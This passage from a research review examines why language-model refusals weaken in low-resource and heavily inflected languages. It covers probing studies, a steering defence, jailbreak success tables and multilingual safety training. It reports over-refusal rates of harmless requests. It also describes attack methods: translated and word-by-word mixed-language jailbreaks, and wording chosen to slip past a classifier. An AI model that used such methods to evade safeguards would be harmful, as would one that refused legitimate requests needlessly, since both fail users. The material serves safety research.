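*Minionese* supports both explanations, depending on the language. In the third tier, which includes Turkish and Hindi, the probes worked well even where the models often complied, as Aziz and colleagues found in their low-resource group. In the lowest tier, the harm signal seemed to break down. The layer-by-layer classification labelled most failures "mixed", with both signals weak, and found no case where a strong harm signal failed to produce a refusal. But these labels depend on the chosen thresholds. Across languages, a stronger harm signal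 went with a weaker refusal signal in Aya and Llama but with a stronger one in Qwen.

The August 2026 study *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found an even weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in each language:

retained share = (*e* · *d*) / (*e* · *e*)

Here *e* is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, and *d* is the same difference in the other language. In the invented example, the scores differ by 7 in English and by 3 in the low-resource language, so the retained share is 3/7, or 43%. These are the study's percentages at layer 16 for directly translated requests:

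| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

A negative value means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Only Swahili on Llama kept more than 10%. Adapting the requests to local culture changed the results by at most about three percentage points, so unfamiliar local content wasn't the main problem.

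The study also reports that the models gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1%. It concludes that they failed to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, but this probably overstates the failure, because a model can refuse in other words. One example is better evidence for the second explanation. Mistral replied in fluent Swahili and complied with a harmful request, so it clearly understood what the user wanted.

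### Why the studies disagree

Different models can't explain the conflict over Yoruba, because Aziz and colleagues and *Minionese* both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Aziz and colleagues | *Minionese* | *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison requests | Ordinary instructions on other subjects | A harmless partner for each harmful request | A set of safe prompts |
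| Layers | 10, 15 or 20, depending on the model | All | Mainly 16 |
| Test for harm | One direction from ten languages | A new probe for each language and layer | Similarity to the English direction |

The comparison requests are probably the most important difference. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so these differ from the harmful requests in subject and style as well as harm. A direction could therefore separate the two sets by subject, such as weapons and recipes, without detecting harm. In *Minionese*, only the harmful phrase differs between a request and its harmless counterpart. If a model can interpret only a few words of a Yoruba request, it may still identify the general subject but miss the phrase that makes the request harmful.

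Aziz and colleagues also tested their approach on harmful requests from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, a set written or edited by Indonesian speakers. With Gemma, their best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on both sets. But the harmless requests still came from Alpaca, so the classifiers may have relied partly on differences in subject or style.

The choice of layer could explain some of the disagreement. In Llama, the harm signal for Yoruba might be detectable at layer 10 and fade by the late layers, in which case both studies would be right. But the choice of layer doesn't explain the Amharic results on Qwen2.5, where Aziz and colleagues found a useful signal at layer 15 and the August study found a slightly negative one at layer 16.

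The retained share depends on the size of the average gap, while the AUC depends on how much the scores overlap. If only 10% of the English gap of 7 remains, the gap is 0.7. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUC is then about 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but about 0.60 with a standard deviation of 2. The groups can therefore be well separated when the retained share is small, but not when it is negative, at least along that direction.

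*Minionese* trained each probe on at most 385 pairs of requests, with each request represented by several thousand numbers, so a probe could easily learn accidental patterns and then do badly on new requests. The August study compared every language with English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, and the pooling may have removed some features specific to English. The August study's researchers also warn that splitting Amharic words into many tokens may distort the measurements, and that their evidence is only correlational.

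Running the matched pairs from *Minionese* through Aziz and colleagues' method, at the same layers, would resolve much of this. For now, there is good evidence that models sometimes detect harm and still don't refuse, especially in languages they read moderately well. It is much less clear whether this is the main failure in isiZulu or Guaraní, since Aziz and colleagues tested neither.

### The few-shot latent gate

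If a model detects harm but its scores are too low, a developer can raise the scores of harmful requests without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a "latent gate" for this, a small classifier that reads the activations and decides whether to strengthen or remove the refusal signal. The developer sets it up in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages.
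2. Combine these into a set of ten directions, and reduce each request's activations to ten numbers, one per direction.
3. Train a logistic classifier on those numbers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language.
4. Choose the cut-off above which the classifier labels a request harmful.

When a user sends a request, the gate adds the shared harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the request harmful, and removes that direction if it doesn't. The amount it adds is

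λ = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores

with both quartiles taken from the high-resource languages. If these were 9 and 0.5 in the invented example, λ would be 8.5. The typical harmful request in the low-resource language would go from 4 to 12.5, well above the refusal threshold of 5, and the typical harmless request would go from 1 to 0.

Aziz and colleagues measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. They compared the gate with two earlier methods that also change activations. CAST adds a direction when a request passes a similarity test, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt. All three used the same training languages and the same 64 target-language examples. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages, and the first row and AdaSteer's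 harmful rate follow from the paper's other figures:

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Latent gate | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer did much worse, so the unmodified models are the more useful comparison. The gate scored about 20 points higher than they did. It made the models refuse many more harmful requests and only a few more harmless ones.

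The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. The gate lowered Llama's average selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 with high-resource data alone, but raised it to 41.5 with the 64 target-language examples. The drop shows the risk that, if the classifier labels a harmful request harmless, the gate removes the signal that might have led to a refusal. In Khmer, Llama refused 44.8% of harmful requests without the gate but only 25.3% with the gate that had no Khmer examples.

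*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes a related repair for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa that needs no labelled examples in the target language. The method holds a model's activations along the English refusal direction. Like the gate, it assumes that the refusal mechanism exists but doesn't activate.

### What the gate leaves unsolved

The failures that remained with the gate had different causes in different models. In 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had wrongly labelled the request harmless, which better calibration might fix. In 67.8% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful, but the model still answered after the gate added the direction. Qwen did this for 52.1% of all harmful requests in Amharic. At least for that layer and direction, a low score can't fully explain these cases.

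Over-refusal was also high in some languages. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests even without the gate, and 48.6% with it.

Aziz and colleagues report that the gate barely changed scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in four of the six languages. This is weak evidence that the gate preserves a model's abilities, because the scores were already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma scored 23.1% in Amharic and 23.0% in Yoruba. The gate added only 0.7% to 2.2% to response time.

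On harmful IndoSafety requests, the gate raised refusal rates from 6.0% to 68.1% on Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% on Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% on Llama. Intervening on every request gave only slightly higher rates. The experiment didn't include harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the models would have refused ordinary questions in Indonesian or Javanese.

The gate needs access to a model's weights and activations, so customers who use a closed model through an online service can't add it themselves. Aziz and colleagues tested it only on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

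They also don't claim that it withstands deliberate attacks. Their tests used harmful requests written in advance, not requests designed to get past the gate. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for wording that the classifier labels harmless, which would cause the gate to remove the refusal signal. People who run their own copy of an open model can leave the gate out.

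## Separating word structure from training coverage

If rich word structure itself weakens safeguards, a model should refuse harmful requests less reliably in Polish, which is heavily inflected but has plenty of training text, than in English. If scarce training text is the cause, weaker refusals should appear not in Polish but in Yoruba, which has little inflection and far less training text.

The table shows the results expected from these and other possible causes for the four combinations. Each entry compares a model's refusals with its refusals in English, counting only the harmful requests it understands.

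| Possible cause | Polish | isiZulu | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich word structure | Weaker | Weaker | Similar | Similar |
| Little training text | Similar | Weaker | Similar | Weaker |
| Little text, made worse by word structure | Similar | Weakest | Similar | Weaker |
| Unfamiliar script | Similar | Similar | Weaker | Similar |
| Poor translation of the test requests | Similar | Unclear | Similar | Unclear |
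| Distance from English | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Specialisation, for a model built for Polish | Similar or stronger | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

Raw attack success rates don't test these predictions well, because they also fall when a model fails to understand the prompt. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found lower success rates in several low-resource languages, but the models didn't refuse more often in those languages. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure".

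Translation quality is hard to separate from scarce data. *Language Unalignability* (2026) cites a small evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 204 languages, with ten sentences in each. Language family and resource level both predicted translation quality. Script was not a significant predictor (p = 0.27), but it overlapped with resource level. Outright failures were about ten times as common in translations from English as in translations into it, and researchers usually translate their test requests from English.

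### The same question in language modelling

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* compared how well 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, predict text. Models trained on agglutinative languages made worse predictions than those trained on fusional languages, even after the analysis accounted for model size, the number of training tokens and language family.

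However, the same content can take up to about five times as many bytes in some languages as in English. The paper therefore used a second set of models, whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for this difference. In these models, average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077), although a real difference of a few percent could remain.

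These experiments show that an apparent effect of word structure can remain after one control for the amount of data and shrink under a better one, although none of them involved refusals. Safety studies often control for data using a language's share of Common Crawl, which is a cruder measure than either of these.

### Multilingual Blending

In 2024, Song and colleagues compared safety across morphological types using a method they called Multilingual Blending. They translated each word of a harmful request into a language chosen at random from a set, usually of four, and kept the mixture if its back-translation was close enough in meaning to the original. They told the model to reply in the same mix of languages, then translated the replies into English and scored them with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments.

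The table gives average bypass rates in percent, calculated from the results for individual mixtures. Each average covers three mixtures, except the Romance figure, which comes from a single mixture.

| Languages in the mixture | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | 55.9 | 23.3 |
| Fusional | 58.1 | 24.2 |
| Agglutinative | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| Several morphological types | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| Germanic | 41.9 | 9.7 |
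| Romance | 40.3 | 10.9 |
| Slavic | 46.0 | 13.4 |
| Several language families | 53.8 | 29.7 |

On GPT-4o, the three single-type averages differed by little more than one reply in 120. Song and colleagues saw no significant difference between them, but concluded that mixing types made attacks more effective. Mixing language families had at least as large an effect on GPT-4o, even though all the languages in those mixtures were fusional. The mixtures of several types also combined unrelated languages, such as Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic, so morphology may explain little of their higher rates.

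The labels weaken the comparison further. All nine single-type mixtures include at least one language that linguists would normally classify differently. The isolating mixtures contain Corsican or Latvian, the fusional ones contain Estonian, and the agglutinative ones contain Bulgarian, Catalan or Croatian. Song and colleagues give Finnish as an example of an agglutinative language in their definitions but label it fusional in their list.

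Translating one word at a time also removes much of the inflection that the experiment was supposed to compare. Turkish expresses "in our houses" as a single word, *evlerimizde*, but a program that translates *in*, *our* and *houses* separately would never produce it.

The language of the reply also affected the rates. GPT-4o's bypass rate on mixed requests was 10% to 16% when it had to answer in English and 27% to 31% when it answered in the same mixture. A toxicity score is also a poor measure of harmful help, since dangerous instructions can be polite. The study is of historical interest because it addressed morphology directly, but it can't show whether morphology matters.

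### Distance and specialisation in eight assistants

In a Brazilian study, *Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance"), da Silva and Westphall (2026) tested two of the other explanations. They chose a "weak" and a "strong" assistant built for each of Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. The weak assistants were older or had less documented safety training. The researchers machine-translated the StrongREJECT requests, tested each assistant in thirteen languages, and translated the replies into English for scoring. They counted any reply with a StrongREJECT score above zero as a successful jailbreak.

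They expected attacks to work better in languages further from the one the assistant was built for, and worse in languages in which the assistant was more specialised. They took distances from URIEL+, a database of language features. For specialisation, they used a reading test, combining the assistant's accuracy in each language with how often its answers matched those it gave in its own language. Their statistical model was

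log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *model* + β₁ × *distance* + β₂ × *specialisation* + *request* + *language*

where *p* is the probability of an unsafe reply. The other terms allow for differences between assistants, requests and languages that distance and specialisation don't explain.

Neither expectation held. An increase of one standard deviation in distance multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 0.89, and the same increase in specialisation multiplied them by 3.11. From a starting rate of 30%, these increases would give rates of about 28% and 57% respectively. The third hypothesis, that distance would predict success better than specialisation, also failed. Most of the variation was between assistants.

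These are some of the success rates in percent, with Llama-3.1-8B as an English-centred reference:

| Assistant | Own language | English | Russian | Finnish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B (Portuguese, weak) | 92 | 98 | 72 | 22 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 (Portuguese, strong) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| LLaMAntino-2 (Italian, weak) | 67 | 65 | 61 | 38 | 3 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (Italian, strong) | 8 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 41 |
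| GPT-SW3 (Swedish, weak) | 59 | 73 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 (Swedish, strong) | 73 | 72 | 27 | 14 | 9 |
| BgGPT-7B (Bulgarian, weak) | 90 | 94 | 88 | 41 | 13 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B (Bulgarian, strong) | 9 | 11 | 7 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (reference) | 3 | 3 | 8 | 25 | 39 |

Swahili was among the safest languages on all four weak assistants but the least safe on three of the four strong ones. Comprehension could explain this. An assistant that rarely refuses would give the most harmful help in the languages it knows best, while one that refuses well in familiar languages would be most likely to fail in an unfamiliar language it can still partly read. Comprehension could also explain why specialisation raised the odds, since specialisation was measured with a reading test, not a safety test. Da Silva and Westphall caution that the result doesn't mean competence causes unsafe behaviour.

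GPT-SW3 split requests in Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian and Arabic into more than three times as many tokens as the Swedish versions, but attacks in these four languages succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time, probably because the model understood the languages poorly.

URIEL+ distance covers many features besides word structure, but comparing some individual languages is informative. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian are all Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, but only Russian and Ukrainian nouns have rich case systems. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 8% of the time in Russian, 5% in Ukrainian and 20% in Bulgarian, so rich noun inflection clearly isn't enough to produce a high rate.

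Finnish had higher rates than Russian on all the strong assistants except the Swedish one. Its long chains of suffixes might contribute, but it also had the most translation problems, accounting for 20 of the 48 translations the researchers excluded. They had reservations about the Swahili translations too. A language model made the final decisions on flagged translations, without human calibration. Each language had only one pair of assistants, and the two differed in size, base model and training data, so the results can't show which part of the training made the stronger ones safer.

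### Polish as a test case

Polish is useful because it combines rich inflection with plenty of text and the Latin alphabet. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a family of Polish language models built by six Polish institutions. They also tested two multilingual models on DoNotAnswer, a widely used English set of 939 requests that models should refuse, and on a Polish version of it. The attack success rates were:

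| Model | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74% | 3.51% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.81% | 2.87% |

These percentages correspond to 7 and 33 successes for Llama, and to 17 and 27 for Mistral-Nemo. The difference for Llama is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for Mistral-Nemo could easily be. Both models still handled more than 96% of the Polish requests safely.

Song and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested one language at a time. The bypass rate was higher in Polish than in English on six of seven models and equal on the seventh, but the differences came from only 3 to 11 replies out of 120. On GPT-4o, Polish had the same rate as Danish, about 2.5%, although Danish has much less inflection. A shortage of Polish refusals in safety training could by itself explain these gaps.

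Kocoń and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included DoNotAnswer or similar material. This contamination would make both models look safer than they are. It could also exaggerate the gap between languages, because training on the English requests would help a model less when the same requests were in Polish.

They therefore generated new requests with another language model, separately in English and Polish. The success rate against Llama was 0.32% in English and 24.27% in Polish, while against Mistral-Nemo it was 28.73% in English and 23.15% in Polish. The two sets aren't translations of each other, and the Polish one includes slang, dialect, typos and code-switching, so the 24-point gap for Llama doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

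Llama and Mistral-Nemo received the same requests, but the gap between their Polish and English results went in opposite directions. If Polish word structure had been the main cause, both models should have done worse in Polish than in English, or at least shifted in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that Llama had strong safety training that worked mainly in English, while Mistral-Nemo had weaker safety training in both languages.

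The PLLuM models vary the training while keeping the language the same. On a Polish test with 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones, Kocoń and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models from the PLLuM family that build on Llama:

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 19.66% | 0.86% |
| PLLuM, instruct version | 78.60% | 1.20% |
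| PLLuM, chat version | 0.76% | 5.27% |

The instruct version had learned to follow Polish instructions, and the chat version had also gone through preference training that included adversarial prompts. Polish grammar was the same for all three versions, yet the attack success rate ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. Rich inflection therefore doesn't prevent a model from refusing reliably, although attacks unlike those in the chat model's training could succeed more often. The results also don't rule out a small effect of word structure that enough training can overcome.

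### What other pairs of languages suggest

Scarce training data explains several results from other studies better than rich word structure does. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to at most 8% of plain requests, even in Turkish, Korean and Telugu, which all build words from chains of suffixes. In *Minionese*, translated attacks on a Llama model succeeded 100% of the time in Yoruba and 97% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations worked more often in Afrikaans, which has simple word forms, than in isiZulu. Welo Data's results cover whole language families, so they can't separate the two causes.

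These comparisons can't settle the question, because each pair differs in several respects. Some of the rates are also too high to show an effect. If a model already answers every request in Yoruba, it can't answer more in isiZulu, however much harder the word forms are. And the lower rate in isiZulu conversations may only mean that the models understood less.

Adding more languages is of limited help in separating word structure from training coverage. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* points out that the Western European languages with the most text tend to have less rich morphology, while morphologically rich languages more often use non-Latin scripts. Related languages also tend to build words in similar ways, so ten Bantu languages aren't ten independent tests. Shah and colleagues studied sycophancy in 38 languages, using resource level, family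 and script as predictors, but not word structure. In an analysis like theirs, the family variable would absorb much of any effect of word structure.

### A controlled test within one language

A better test would change the word forms and keep the language the same. In Turkish, "our house" can be *evimiz*, with a suffix, or informally *bizim ev*, with a separate word for "our". A question can also change person without changing the task or how harmful it is. *Haritayı nasıl açarım?* means "How do I open the map?" and *Haritayı nasıl açarız?* means "How do we open the map?"

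Korean offers even more variation. According to *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025), a Korean verb can take up to seven suffixes in a fixed order. Verb endings also mark speech style, which shows the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles, two of which are becoming rare. "Go" in a question can be *gayo* in everyday polite speech or *gamnikka* in formal speech. Because the styles differ in politeness, which might affect refusals regardless of word structure, a Korean test would need to vary other suffixes as well.

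A full test could work like this:

1. Native speakers write several hundred harmful requests from scratch. For each one they write a harmless partner with the same sentence structure.
2. They write each request and its partner in several natural forms, some common in everyday text and some rare.
3. Other native speakers, who don't know the purpose of the test, check that all the forms are natural and have the same meaning. The researchers discard any that fail.
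4. The researchers select forms that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens per word. In a separate comparison, they vary the number of tokens and keep the forms about equally common.
5. They check that the model understands every form equally well, for example by asking it to explain harmless sentences that use the same endings.
6. They send each version several times and record refusals, over-refusals and usable harmful help.

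Native speakers are particularly important in the third step because language models can confuse similar word forms. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, judge models often mixed up two polite Korean speech styles. Adding a simple rule that checked the suffixes raised the judge models' average agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94.

The effect of word form would be

effect = (*H*common − *H*rare) − (*N*common − *N*rare)

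where *H* is the refusal rate for harmful requests and *N* is the rate for their harmless partners. Suppose refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% with common forms to 80% with rare ones, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 5% to 3%. The effect would be 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. Subtracting the harmless requests removes any general tendency of the model to refuse less when it sees a rare form.

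Comparing versions of the same request also makes small effects easier to detect. If a model refused 24 of 300 harmful requests only in the common form and 9 only in the rare form, the refusal rates would differ by 5 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

If refusals dropped for rare forms even with the token count held constant, the form itself would be a likely cause. If they dropped only when the token count rose, the tokenizer would be the better explanation. Repeating the test in Finnish and isiZulu would show whether the effect grows when text is scarce. To test training coverage directly, researchers could train two copies of one open model on the same refusal examples, using only common word forms for one copy and a wide range of forms for the other.

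Existing studies use parts of this design. *How I Aligned Your Model* comes closest because it compares several wordings of a request within each language and includes harmless controls. However, its paraphrases change the vocabulary and sentence structure as well as the endings. Tan and colleagues changed only inflections, but they worked in English, where the results were often ungrammatical, and didn't measure refusals. *Minionese* pairs each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, but it compares different languages, scripts and mixtures, not different forms of the same words.

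## Training models to refuse in many languages

The PLLuM results suggest that training affects how reliably a model refuses in Polish far more than grammar does. A developer who wants reliable refusals in dozens of languages therefore needs good training examples in each one, or a way to carry over what the model learned in English. Defending a model with instructions in the prompt takes fewer resources, but it protects some languages better than others. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reports a test in which GPT-4o had to check its own replies and still gave unsafe ones 2.3% of the time in Korean and 32.9% of the time in Telugu.

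### Where the examples come from

| Approach | Main costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Translate English safety data | Translation and quality checks | Local dangers, and any meaning lost in translation |
| Have native speakers write the data | Time and money | Languages for which the developer can't recruit enough people |
| Transfer English behaviour through the training objective | Access to the model's weights, and good safety training in English | Local dangers, and anything the model handles badly in English |

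Translating training examples into other languages can be difficult because a language model with good safety training may refuse to translate a harmful request. Translation errors also matter. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

A model can also produce its own training examples. In the Self-Defence method that Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model writes safe replies in English and translates them into other languages. Training on this data lowered ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies by about 6 percentage points for plain translated requests and by about 21 points when the prompt included a jailbreak instruction. The training also made the model less useful.

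Another option is to train a model on a stronger model's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this with small open models and OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, training on unfiltered replies raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because o1-mini's ambiguous replies to borderline requests confused the smaller models.

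### The template method

*How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026, combines translation with some local content. The researchers started with 2,500 harmful English requests from WildGuardMix and expanded them into 44 languages. They used one language model to write the data and another, from a different developer, to judge it:

1. The writer replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots. A harmless equivalent would be turning "Write a thank-you note for my neighbour" into "Write a thank-you note for my [helper]". The judge checks that the template makes sense and keeps the original purpose. After two failed retries, the researchers drop the request.
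2. The writer translates the text around the slots. If the judge finds a problem, the writer corrects only the faulty part, in up to three rounds.
3. The writer adds two paraphrases and fills all three templates with harmful phrases, for a maximum of 15 versions per request and language.
4. It also fills the templates with harmless phrases. The results look like harmful requests but deserve an answer.
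5. Where they fit, it uses local groups, organisations and events from a list compiled for each language.
6. The judge checks the finished requests.

The slots help with translation because the writer sees an ordinary sentence instead of a harmful request. Nearly all the translated templates (99.5%) passed the checks, but filling the slots was harder. The judge accepted only 52% of the harmless versions, and about three quarters of the rejected ones were still unsafe. The local lists suited 28% of the templates.

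The final dataset has about 1.8 million requests, including 207,000 harmless ones and 97,000 with local content. All 1.8 million come from 2,500 English requests, so the dataset covers far fewer kinds of harm than its size suggests. The researchers set aside 500 of the original requests, with all their versions, for testing.

### Case and gender endings

Pasting a noun into a slot usually works in English but often fails in an inflected language. In Polish, "a thank-you note for my neighbour" is *podziękowanie dla mojego sąsiada* if the neighbour is a man. If the note is for a female teacher (*nauczycielka*), the phrase becomes *podziękowanie dla mojej nauczycielki*. The noun takes a case ending, and the word for "my", which is outside the slot, changes to match the noun's gender.

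The researchers found that simply pasting in the chosen words produced ungrammatical requests. They mention isiZulu prefixes, Korean particles and the case endings of Slavic and Baltic languages as typical problems. The writer therefore composes each whole request around the chosen words, adjusting endings and nearby words as needed.

An earlier version of the method had a language model check the grammar afterwards. In an audit of the German data, most of the errors it reported were false positives, and some of its corrections introduced new errors, so the researchers removed the check. Safety experts who spoke the languages later rated a sample of the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but they covered only 11 languages, most of which had one or two raters.

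Composing whole requests also lets the same noun appear in several forms in the training data. This might help if models refuse less reliably when a harmful word has an unfamiliar ending, but the study didn't test this.

### Gains and costs

The researchers trained several open models in two stages, starting with example replies. Refusals made up 10.5% of this first stage, answers to harmless requests from the safety data 16%, and general instructions the remaining 73.5%. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a better reply more likely relative to a worse one. For Apertus, an open model developed in Switzerland, 91% of the DPO pairs contrasted a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal.

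Each cell below gives the percentages before training, after the first stage and after both stages. The first two columns are averages over 60 languages for requests based on HarmBench. The last two are scores on English tests of knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
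| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

All four models answered fewer harmful requests after both stages, and the two Apertus models also refused fewer harmless ones. The share of harmful requests that Olmo answered fell by 18.6 percentage points, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose by 17.1 points. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the experts disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels they checked.

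Llama's over-refusal barely changed on these requests, but its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test of prompts meant to be harmless. The study's judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so even a good model would refuse some of them. Still, a developer who checked only the first set of requests would miss a large change in Llama's behaviour.

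Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data partly caused the drop, and one of their comparisons supports this. When they trained the base version of Apertus 1.5 on the safety data alone, it scored 66.8, close to its original 67.6. When they added the general data, it scored 58.0. The original Apertus, however, scored about 45 with or without the general data.

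The training also helped against requests with jailbreak wording. Llama's attack success rate on these fell from 24.6% to 0.5%, and Apertus-8B's from 31.8% to 0.2%. But the training data contained jailbreak wording too, so these rates may not hold for unfamiliar attacks. The study also did not test attacks made over a conversation, which were much more effective than single requests in Marx and Dunaiski's experiments.

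### Languages left out of training

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. After both stages, Apertus-8B answered an average of 2.3% of the harmful requests in these languages, compared with 1.1% in the languages it had trained on. Llama's averages were 2.1% and 2.0%. Results for some individual languages were less even. The cells show the percentage of harmful requests answered before and after training.

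| Language | In the training data? | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Yes | 11.4 → 1.4 | 33.0 → 2.8 | 19.5 → 2.1 |
| Turkish | Yes | 8.9 → 0.9 | 31.1 → 2.2 | 29.2 → 2.1 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Basque | No | 13.7 → 1.7 | 15.0 → 4.0 | 29.2 → 1.5 |
| Georgian | No | 13.7 → 1.3 | 6.3 → 1.9 | 21.3 → 2.2 |
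| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| isiZulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

Rates in Polish and Turkish fell to about the same level as in Yoruba, so rich inflection didn't stop the training from working. Rates in Basque and Georgian also fell sharply on all three models, which is more striking because both languages build long words from many parts and neither has a close relative in the training data.

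Training Apertus on Swahili wasn't enough to protect it in isiZulu, a related Bantu language. The attack success rate fell from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili but by less than three points in isiZulu. Olmo became much more vulnerable in Amharic even though its training data included Amharic examples. It may have learned to understand and write Amharic better without learning to refuse reliably, but the attack success rates alone can't show this.

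All three researchers also worked on Apertus 1.5, so the Apertus results are partly a developer's tests of its own models. The tests cover many richly inflected languages, including Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish and most Slavic languages, but omit others, such as Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

### Matching the English preference

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to transfer safety from English with much less data. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains a model to prefer safe replies as strongly in other languages as it does in English. They measure this preference with the reward gap, which compares a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request:

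gap = log P(safe reply) / *n*ₛ − log P(unsafe reply) / *n*ᵤ

Here P is the probability the model gives to a reply, and *n*ₛ and *n*ᵤ are the numbers of tokens in the two replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. On the same 100 requests, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time in Swahili.

The training objective has two parts:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

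The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed, and β is a scaling constant. With β = 1, an English gap of 1.5 and a Swahili gap of 0.1, the first part of the loss is 1.96, and it falls to 0 when the Swahili gap reaches 1.5. The second part penalizes changes to the model's activations for English requests, written as *h*₀ before training and *h* during it.

Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English preference pairs, plus machine translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. These are Llama's attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent:

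| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO on the same data | 6.4 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

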